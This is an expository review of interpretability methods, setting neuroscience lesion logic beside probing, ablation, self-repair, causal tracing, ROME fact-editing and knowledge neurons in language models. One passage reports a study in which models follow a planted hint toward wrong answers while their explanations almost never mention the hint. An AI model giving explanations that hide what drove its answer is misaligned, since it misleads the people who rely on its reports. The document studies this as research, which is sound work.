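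Even a selective probe does not show whether the network needs the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense was the same in every example. Knowing the tense could not help with that task, yet probes could still detect it in the trained models. Much of the information seemed to come from the word representations the models started with. Models even encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise.

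In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by deleting that information from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer detect the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, compared with erasing the same number of random directions. Probe accuracy did not predict this effect well. Erasing part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse, while erasing some other properties that probes detected easily made little difference.

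Erasing one property can also remove a correlated one, and it leaves behind information in forms that a linear probe can't detect. Despite these limits, the general rule that a network uses what a probe can detect has been overturned. Claims based on a probe alone are best narrowed to saying that the information is present.

The obvious remedy is to intervene on what the probe found, but the intervention needs its own control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, three of the four tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. These explanations don't show whether the models were still drawing on the expert's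 hint as they wrote them.

In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's activity that captured the hinted option with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect). Editing activity along that direction had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry in all three repeats. Many papers would have included no further control, but he then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so that it contained no information about which option the hint had named. Editing along the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

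Most of the effect therefore had little to do with the hint's identity. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but that result is weaker because the edits being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the hint is "not established". He doesn't claim it is absent, because the models might use the hint by a route he didn't test.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

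Researchers often name a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with several collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, books and questions from a website. A neuron, or a combination of neurons, could appear to stand for one clear concept in one collection and a different concept in another.

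They traced part of the cause to the collections, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English. In Poldrack's terms the starting probabilities had changed. Imagine a neuron that fires strongly on 40% of sentences about sport and 40% of lists of dates. If a collection has a hundred sports sentences for every list of dates, nearly all the top examples will be about sport, and a careful reader will call it a sport neuron. Reverse the proportions and it becomes a date neuron. Reading more examples from the same collection will not reveal the mistake. (Labels on SAE features are exposed to the same error.)

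When a label of this kind fails on new text, it is narrowed to the original collection, where it did describe the neuron's strongest responses. The failure overturns the stronger claim that the neuron encodes only that concept.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known argument over a probe concerns a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated legal games, it predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time.

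To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activity. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They then altered the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on some square, and checked which moves the network predicted to be legal. Measured against the altered board, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so memorised games are an unlikely explanation.

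*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2023) concluded that a network trained to predict Othello moves had a nonlinear representation of the board that it used to choose moves. Within months, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) challenged the claim that the representation was nonlinear. It trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and accuracy rose above 99%. Wattenberg had worked on both papers.

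The algebra explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let *r* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = r × t

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can add *r* and *t* in any proportion, but it can't multiply them. If black and white are to move equally often, *r* alone says nothing about colour. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it worked, and its success made the network's code look more complicated than it was. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by simply pushing its activity along the "mine" and "yours" directions, about as effectively as the original method.

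The claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation has held, and a second kind of intervention has strengthened it. The claim that the network encodes the board as a nonlinear record of black and white has been reinterpreted, though every number in the original paper can still be correct.

People have argued more about the term "world model". *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 post by interpretability researchers, looked at how the network works out the board. It reported many neurons that seemed to apply narrow rules to a few squares each, along the lines of "if this square was just played and those two are occupied, then the disc between them has flipped". The researchers' best guess was that the board representation is the sum of many such rules, although they couldn't exclude a general procedure as well. This doesn't contradict the probes, because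 a network can arrive at an accurate board by a clumsy method. It does count against taking "world model" to mean that the network had discovered the compact rules of Othello.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested behaviour instead. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should then allow the same continuations. The network trained on random games did well. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did badly, although it too mostly predicted legal moves. In 2025 Vafa and a different group of colleagues retrained their own Othello networks to output the board, and many of the boards were wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. Those networks seem to have kept roughly as much information about the board as their task required.

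The claim that Othello networks contain a world model has therefore been narrowed. It holds for a network trained on random games, if "world model" means an internal record of the board that affects the network's moves. It has not held for Othello networks in general, and the evidence that any of them contains a single compact set of rules is poor.

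## Inferring a function from damage

In the 1950s, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could still repeat six digits in order, but he couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. This is evidence, but not proof, that the removed tissue forms long-term memories and that short-term memory depends on something else.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another, a single dissociation. It is weaker evidence for separate systems than it looks. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a damaged knee, which may stop someone running but not walking, because both use the knee but running demands more of it. Similarly, long-term memory might demand more than short-term memory from a single system.

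In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a remedy, the double dissociation, which requires a second patient with the opposite pattern. For memory, that patient was KF. After a head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. If long-term memory were just the harder task, KF should have lost it first. His case also challenged the leading theory of the 1960s, in which everything entered long-term memory through short-term memory. When Tim Shallice, who later studied KF, first heard reports of the case, he said it was theoretically impossible.

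Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) sets out the assumptions needed to infer how healthy minds work from patients with brain damage. The mind has to consist of somewhat independent components, arranged in the same way in everyone. Damage has to remove or weaken components without adding new ones or reorganising the rest.

### Why the scores have to cross

In 1988 Shallice showed that it isn't enough for each patient to do better on a different task. Suppose two patients have these scores:

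| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, mild damage | 90% | 60% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 10% | 30% |

A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but damage to a single system could produce all four scores. This could happen if performance on task 1 survives mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A would then have lost less of the system than B and would score higher than B on both tasks.

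It is different if A beats B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2. Let *r* be the amount of the system that a patient has left, and assume that having more of it never makes performance worse. Then

A beats B on task 1, so r(A) > r(B)

B beats A on task 2, so r(B) > r(A)

They can't both be true, so a single system with a single level of damage can't explain the scores. HM and KF pass this test, since HM did far better than KF with digits and far worse at learning.

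The proof assumes that more of the system never worsens performance. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. Suppose a process that suppresses distractions helps people read in a noisy room but makes them worse at noticing a quiet alarm. If two patients differ only in the strength of this process, each will do better than the other on one of the tasks. Damage can also improve performance. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the Sprague effect, in which an injury to the visual cortex impairs vision and a second injury, in the midbrain on the other side, partly restores it.

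Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, in which scores on two tasks must rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single process can't produce this pattern if each score always changes in the same direction as that process increases. The test shows that there are at least two processes, but Kadlec and van Rooij found in *Beyond Existence* that the two needn't be independent. For example, one task's score could be *p* and the other's *p + q*, where a second process *q* always equals −p². The second score is then p − p², which rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls, so the scores pass the test even though *p* completely determines *q*.

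### Double dissociations without separate modules

David Plaut raised a more practical objection in 1995, when he damaged a small artificial network that read words by way of their meanings. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the network and the two patients it was meant to explain. CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Researchers would usually infer from this that the brain has separate components for the two types of word.

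Plaut's network had no such components. All 40 words it had learned used the same connections. Letters activated units that stood for features of meaning, and a group of "clean-up" units then pushed a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Removing connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Plaut had given concrete words more features, so they relied more on the clean-up units.

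Bullinaria thinks this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two places that Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two types of word, even if neither place served only one type. But according to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either place could produce either deficit, which is harder to explain that way. They found something similar in a simpler network when they removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings in 100 trained copies. Most copies then had a larger error on abstract words, but at every level of damage some had a larger error on concrete words. However, a larger error on one type of word is a much easier standard to meet than crossed scores.

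Chance may explain some of these cases. Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) attributed apparent double dissociations in a single-route network to the two tails of a bell curve. The same could happen with people, because the best-known patients are the ones with the most striking deficits. Network size also matters, because one unit in a very small network can handle so much of the processing that it is effectively a module. When Bullinaria and Nick Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations disappeared, leaving only a single dissociation. But Bullinaria later got a strong double dissociation from a large network by setting how regular an item was against how often it appeared in training.

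Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed the inference to be logically conclusive, although Teuber did write of "conclusive proof". Davies thinks a double dissociation supports separate components if they explain it better than the alternatives do. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, add that the main achievement of lesion studies has been to identify the components of a mental ability, wherever in the brain they are. Chater is more sceptical but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks double dissociation is unreliable as a general principle and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits.

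The general rule that a double dissociation proves separate modules has been overturned, but the argument from HM and KF still holds because it doesn't depend on that rule. KF formed long-term memories despite impaired short-term memory, so short-term memory can't be the only way into long-term memory.

### Silencing a region and removing it

Lesion logic also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats could still do this 5–10 days after permanently losing the relevant motor cortex. But when the team used a drug to silence a much smaller part of the same area in five trained rats, the rats' performance collapsed. One rat that underwent both procedures had severe trouble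 under the drug but none ten days after the lesion.

The team then silenced a brain region called Nif in adult zebra finches, and the birds sang something like the babbling of young birds. In other birds, the team destroyed Nif. These birds didn't sing at all for two days and then sang almost normally, so they can't have relearned the song through practice.

Nif sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song. In four birds, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain. HVC activity dropped sharply at first, and some of the early songs were badly degraded. By the second day, both the songs and the pattern of activity had returned to normal. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, but HVC could produce the song without Nif after adjusting. A researcher who had silenced Nif instead of destroying it might well have concluded that Nif generates the song.

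In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) checked whether HVC's other forebrain inputs might have taken over from Nif. They destroyed Nif and two of these inputs in the same birds, and the songs still recovered quickly.

Permanent lesions are not always the better guide, since recovery can hide what a region normally does. *Methods matter* gives the example of two areas in the monkey brain that can each trigger eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a passing deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one. A researcher who destroyed just one would wrongly conclude that it plays no part in eye movements.

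Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, researchers would need to test every combination of damaged and intact regions. The eight regions they studied in each hemisphere have 256 such combinations. Their stroke patients had only 77 patterns of damage on the left side, so they had to use machine learning to predict the rest.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The simulated microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied had none of these complications, because it didn't heal or adjust. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. All three games still started after the removal of any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started after the removal of any one of another 1,560. Removing any one of the remaining 385 or so stopped one or two of the games.

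Some transistors were necessary for only one game. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, they form a perfect double dissociation. But neither transistor is specific to its game, because the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. For example, a transistor might carry a 1 into a certain column during addition. A game that never uses that carry while starting up would run without the transistor, but a small change to the game's code could make the transistor essential.

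The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start. Naming a transistor's function after the game would be a mistake, because a game uses far too many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Behaviours that simple are very difficult to find in neuroscience.

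### What to put in place of a missing part

Researchers who ablate parts of neural networks face many of the same problems. Hu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues as evidence that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor predictor of its importance to the task. An early assumption had been that the most selective units, such as one that responds only to cats, would matter most. But other units may do the same job as a selective unit, or later layers may not use its output. Some selective units do matter, since later studies found interpretable units that affected a network's behaviour.

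Unlike a surgeon, a researcher who ablates part of a model also has to choose what replaces its output, because later layers still take a value from that part as input. The usual choices are 0 (zero ablation), the part's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resampling ablation).

Suppose a model is judging whether a statement is true, and one neuron has an activity of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. On a true statement, the model's preference for the right answer is

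preference = 3 + (activity − 5)

where a negative number means that the model gives the wrong answer. The verdict on this neuron depends on the replacement:

| Replacement | Activity | Preference | Apparent role of the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | Essential |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | Helps a little |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | 4 | None |
| Value from a false statement | 4 | 2 | Provides half the preference |

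Zero ablation lowers the preference by 6 points, but only 1 of those comes from losing the information that this statement is true. The other 5 come from removing the neuron's average activity, which is the same for every statement. The later layers are affected much as HVC is just after it loses its input from Nif. An activity of 0 is also far outside the neuron's normal range, and a real network might respond to it unpredictably.

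These methods test different things, so none is simply wrong. Mean ablation tests what happens without information about the particular input, while resampling tests what happens with information from a different input. The description "we ablated the neuron" is therefore incomplete unless it names the method, and the choice of method can also change which parts seem to belong to a circuit.

### Networks that seem to repair themselves

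Sometimes ablation does less harm than expected because other parts of the model compensate. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a few attention heads copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in 2022, ablated these heads and found that others, which they called backup heads, began to contribute more to the right answer. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensated for one another in a similar way, which they called the hydra effect.

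Compensation makes a part look less important than it is:

observed drop = the part's own contribution − compensation by other parts

If a head contributes 4 points and other parts make up 3 of them, ablating the head costs only 1 point.

Unlike a finch's brain, the network can't have adjusted over time, because its weights stay fixed. Any compensation must come from computations it could already perform. Some parts might switch on when others fail, or some might already have been counteracting the ablated part and have less to counteract once it is gone. McDougall and colleagues found a GPT-2 head that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. If an ablation weakens the prediction, this head suppresses it less.

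In 2024, Rushing and Nanda made the most systematic study of self-repair. They attributed part of it to the rescaling step in transformers, which can amplify what is left after an ablation, and part of it to a few neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated. The amount of repair varied widely between inputs, and they thought a single explanation was unlikely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. They gave four open language models pairs of statements that differed in a single fact, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the model's verdict. The team called these neurons the core. Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied it along a scale:

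dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) ÷ (value on the partner statement − normal value)

The midpoint is halfway between the core's values on the two statements. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the core its value from the partner statement. In the example above, zero ablation is a dose of −5 and mean ablation is a dose of 0.

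At each dose, the team measured how much various later components supported the right answer. They found that between −1 and 1 the contribution of most components roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a baseline of 0 and a slope of −2 contributes −2 in the normal model, so it opposes the right answer. When the dose falls to 0, its contribution rises to 0. Someone who compared the model only before and after an ablation would see a gain of 2 points and might call it repair, although the component still follows the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

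A component that switched on in an emergency would instead stay flat until the core's signal had fallen far enough, then rise. To tell the two apart, the team fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed on the core's signal. Rescaling, which Rushing and Nanda had thought important, explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

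At least where the team tested self-repair, these results revise the idea that other parts are held in reserve until something fails. Those parts do offset some of the damage, so ablation can still underestimate a part's importance.

The new account has less support as a general explanation. It rests mainly on one true-or-false task, with the answer read from a single word. The team chose components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "lie", so 52 out of 81 isn't an estimate for whole networks. The team also acknowledges that its tests show a smooth response, but that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. Three of the GPT-2 heads didn't follow the rule, and the team did not test Chinchilla, so some backup parts may still switch on only when others fail.

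## Assigning a function to a place

Showing that a place matters to an ability is easier than saying what the place is for. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how far brain functions are tied to particular places. Ptak and colleagues recount how Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' brains and concluded that the amount of tissue removed mattered, not its location. Thomas later re-examined some of Lashley's data and found that parietal damage, whatever its size, affected how rats ran mazes. Few people now hold Lashley's view in full, but some claims about particular places have held up much better than others.

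### Broca's area and speech

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying patient named Leborgne, who seemed to understand what people said to him but could say little except "tan". The autopsy revealed damage to the left frontal lobe. A second patient, Lelong, could still say only a few words and had damage in much the same place. Broca concluded that the faculty of articulate speech was located in this region, now called Broca's area.

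Broca preserved both brains without cutting into them, so he saw only the damage at the surface. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues put the brains in an MRI scanner. The damage in both ran deep and reached a bundle of fibres that links the frontal lobe to regions further back. Leborgne had also lost his insula. The worst of his surface damage was in front of the part that most researchers now call Broca's area, while Lelong's surface damage covered only the rear of that area. Either man could have lost his speech because of the deeper damage, or because regions elsewhere had become disconnected from each other, the kind of effect that lesion network mapping tries to trace.

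Other studies supported the same conclusion. Mohr and colleagues reported in 1978 that damage confined to Broca's area usually causes temporary muteness, not the lasting language disorder called Broca's aphasia. In 2012 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found patches in the area that respond to language beside patches that respond to almost any demanding task, which helps explain why activity there was weak evidence of language in Poldrack's count. In 2015 Flinker and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface while people spoke, and found that Broca's area was active before each word but mostly inactive while the word was being said.

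The claim that speech is located in Broca's area alone has been overturned. The area does contribute to language, probably in part by preparing words before the motor cortex produces them. Broca's clinical observation has also held up, since damage to the left frontal lobe and the tissue beneath it can take away speech while leaving much of comprehension intact.

### The amygdala and fear

The amygdala is a small cluster of nuclei in each temporal lobe. Rats with damage there have trouble learning to fear a tone that comes before a shock. The best-known human case is a woman called SM, who lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. Adolphs and colleagues reported in 1994 that she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces. When Feinstein and colleagues later exposed her to live snakes, a haunted house and frightening films, she reported almost no fear.

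Part of SM's trouble recognising fear in faces came from not looking at the eyes. In 2005, Adolphs and colleagues found that she recognised fear normally when they told her to look there. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues asked SM and two other patients with the same damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy people. This was a larger surprise, because research on mice had suggested that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide, so the patients should have been less likely to panic.

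This narrowed the claim, because people seem to need the amygdala to fear many external threats but not to feel fear itself. The evidence comes from only three patients, whose disease began early enough that their brains may have adapted. Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the work on rats, thinks the word "fear" is part of the problem. In his view, the amygdala detects threats and triggers defensive reactions, and the conscious feeling of fear depends on other areas as well.

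### The fusiform face area

In 1997 Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people and found that in 12 of them, a patch on the underside of the brain responded more to faces than to common objects. They proposed that it was specialised for perceiving faces.

Isabel Gauthier and colleagues thought it might instead be specialised for telling apart similar things that a person knows well, with faces as the most familiar example. They trained people to recognise "greebles", a family of invented objects, and the area's response to greebles grew. They also found stronger responses to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Defenders of the face account reply that these effects are usually much smaller than the response to faces.

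James Haxby and colleagues raised a different objection in 2001. They could tell which kind of object someone was viewing from the pattern of activity across a wide stretch of cortex, even after leaving out the voxels that responded most to that kind of object. So there is information about faces outside the face area. But this doesn't show that the brain uses that information, and a successful probe of a model has the same limitation.

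Two later results supported specialisation. In 2006 Tsao and colleagues recorded from single cells in a face-selective patch of monkey cortex, and 97% of the visually responsive cells preferred faces. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues ran current through electrodes over the face area of a man awaiting epilepsy surgery. He said the doctor's face had turned into somebody else's, while objects in the room changed little or not at all.

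The claim that the area plays a special part in seeing faces has largely held up, though experience affects where the specialisation ends up. Ptak and colleagues describe work in which people who couldn't read responded to faces about equally on both sides of the brain, while in readers the response leaned to the right, apparently because reading had taken over part of the left side.

### Tracing a fact through a language model

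Language models can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", so something in their weights must carry that fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with a method they called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save all its internal activity.
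2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activity at one layer and one token, then let the rest of the model compute as usual.

effect of a state = P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues averaged the results of this test over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall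 facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to where the model predicts the answer.

They tested this idea by rewriting a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix *W* of an MLP as a lookup table. A pattern of activity *k* (the key) stands for the subject, and the output *Wk* (the value) carries what the layer adds about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME gets the key by averaging the MLP's activity over short texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it changes the weights:

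new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ ÷ (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

*C* records which keys are common in ordinary text. If the input to the new matrix is *k*, the fraction cancels and the output is exactly *v*. For a different key *k′*, the correction is scaled by uᵀk′ ÷ uᵀk, which is small for most other subjects.

ROME worked well in 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL. After editing, the false answer was more probable than the true one for essentially every edited prompt and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the model still favoured the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, much as the traces had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts.

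### Editing where the fact is not

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the traces and the edits agree for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6 than a fact with a weak one. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. They edited each fact at several layers and scored how much of the possible improvement ROME achieved:

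rewrite score = (P(false answer) after − P(false answer) before) ÷ (1 − P(false answer) before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between trace and score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in scores, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8%.

That comparison is a little unfair to causal tracing, because ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left the traces little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and success varied more in those tests. The traces still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They worked best when the edit had to work on the same noisy input that causal tracing uses, but even then, picking an early-to-middle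 layer worked better than using the traces.

This doesn't contradict the agreement Meng and colleagues found between traces and edits, because they averaged both over many facts. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18 is just as easy to edit at layer 6.

An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because a transformer sums the contributions of its layers. Suppose three layers each add 2 points for "Seattle", and an edit to a fourth layer, which held nothing about the Space Needle, adds 10 points for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris" by 10 points to 6, although the other three layers still support "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME overrides facts in roughly this way. They admit it is puzzling that the choice of layer matters so little, since shuffling a model's layers usually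 breaks it.

A successful ROME edit is also weak evidence of storage because ROME searches for whatever output *v* produces the new answer, and that search can succeed wherever the output has enough influence. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed the same problem with edits for truthfulness rather than facts. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and made its answers more truthful by editing those heads. With the original style of edit, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit, 16 random heads often did as well, and both sets did about as well as retraining across all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads and found that five worked equally well alone, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads kept only a slight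 advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

Meng and colleagues can fairly reply that they never tied each fact to one layer. They had conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact equally well, which fits the finding that edits work almost anywhere. Hase and colleagues also defend tracing for learning which tokens and components carry factual information. That use of tracing has held up in other kinds of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including some that fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the early MLPs mattered at the last token of the subject.

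The traces are much less reliable at identifying single layers. Restoring one MLP usually does little, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes it harder to tell which layer matters. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for the wording "is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording.

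### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had claimed more specifically that a few MLP neurons in BERT express each fact. To find these neurons, they raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the probability of the right answer was to that activity at each step. They kept the neurons that had high totals for most wordings of the same fact.

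Dai and colleagues selected about four neurons per fact this way, but they had adjusted the cutoff until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing those neurons are better evidence than the count. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the selected neurons' output weights to insert a new fact, the new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they used random neurons. They called this a proof of concept and expected that changing more neurons would work better.

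Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers. Silencing the plural neuron made words such as "several" less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which isn't a plural word but tends to appear with plurals. Silencing such neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the grammatical predictions. In an earlier test, factual edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns in how words go together, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

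Finding grammar neurons doesn't count against fact neurons, since a network could have both. The weak edits and the response to "scattered" are stronger evidence against fact neurons.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether a ROME edit changes what should follow from it. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is a harsh test, because the model had also learned that Rome is the capital of Italy, and Meng and colleagues had already said their edits work in only one direction. Language models also often fail to reverse facts they learned in ordinary training. A failure with synonyms is harder to excuse. After ROME made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

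*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) offers another account of what such neurons do, based on the last MLP of GPT-2 small. Balogh scored neurons by Dai and colleagues' method for 20 prompts, and many of the same neurons scored highly each time, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top neurons to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. He concludes that these neurons adjust predictions that earlier parts of the model have already made. In BERT, however, Dai and colleagues had found almost no overlap between the neurons for different kinds of fact, and Balogh leaves open whether his account applies to BERT.

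The finding that these neurons affect how BERT expresses facts has held up. Researchers have reinterpreted the idea that the neurons store those facts, but they haven't agreed on a replacement.

### Where facts seem to be

Two studies from 2026 had rather different results. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 facts in each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they tried to skip as many layers as possible at the name. They fed the skipped layers activity from a prompt about Bill Gates, and a set of layers passed only if the model still said "German".

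On average, Llama needed about six steps and Qwen eight, counting the initial conversion of the name into numbers. A third of Llama's sets and over three quarters of Qwen's had gaps between layers. For about 80% of facts, the search also found a second working set, usually longer and deeper in the model. Hochman and colleagues think this may explain Hase's result, because an edit could succeed by changing any step that recall depends on. They didn't test this by editing. They don't know whether the models use the second set without intervention, so some of the redundancy may exist only under intervention.

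In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found much more local functions by looking for single MLP neurons that respond steadily to one person or place across many prompts. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate for Barack Obama was a neuron in layer 2, which also responded to most misspellings of his name. Multiplying its activity by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

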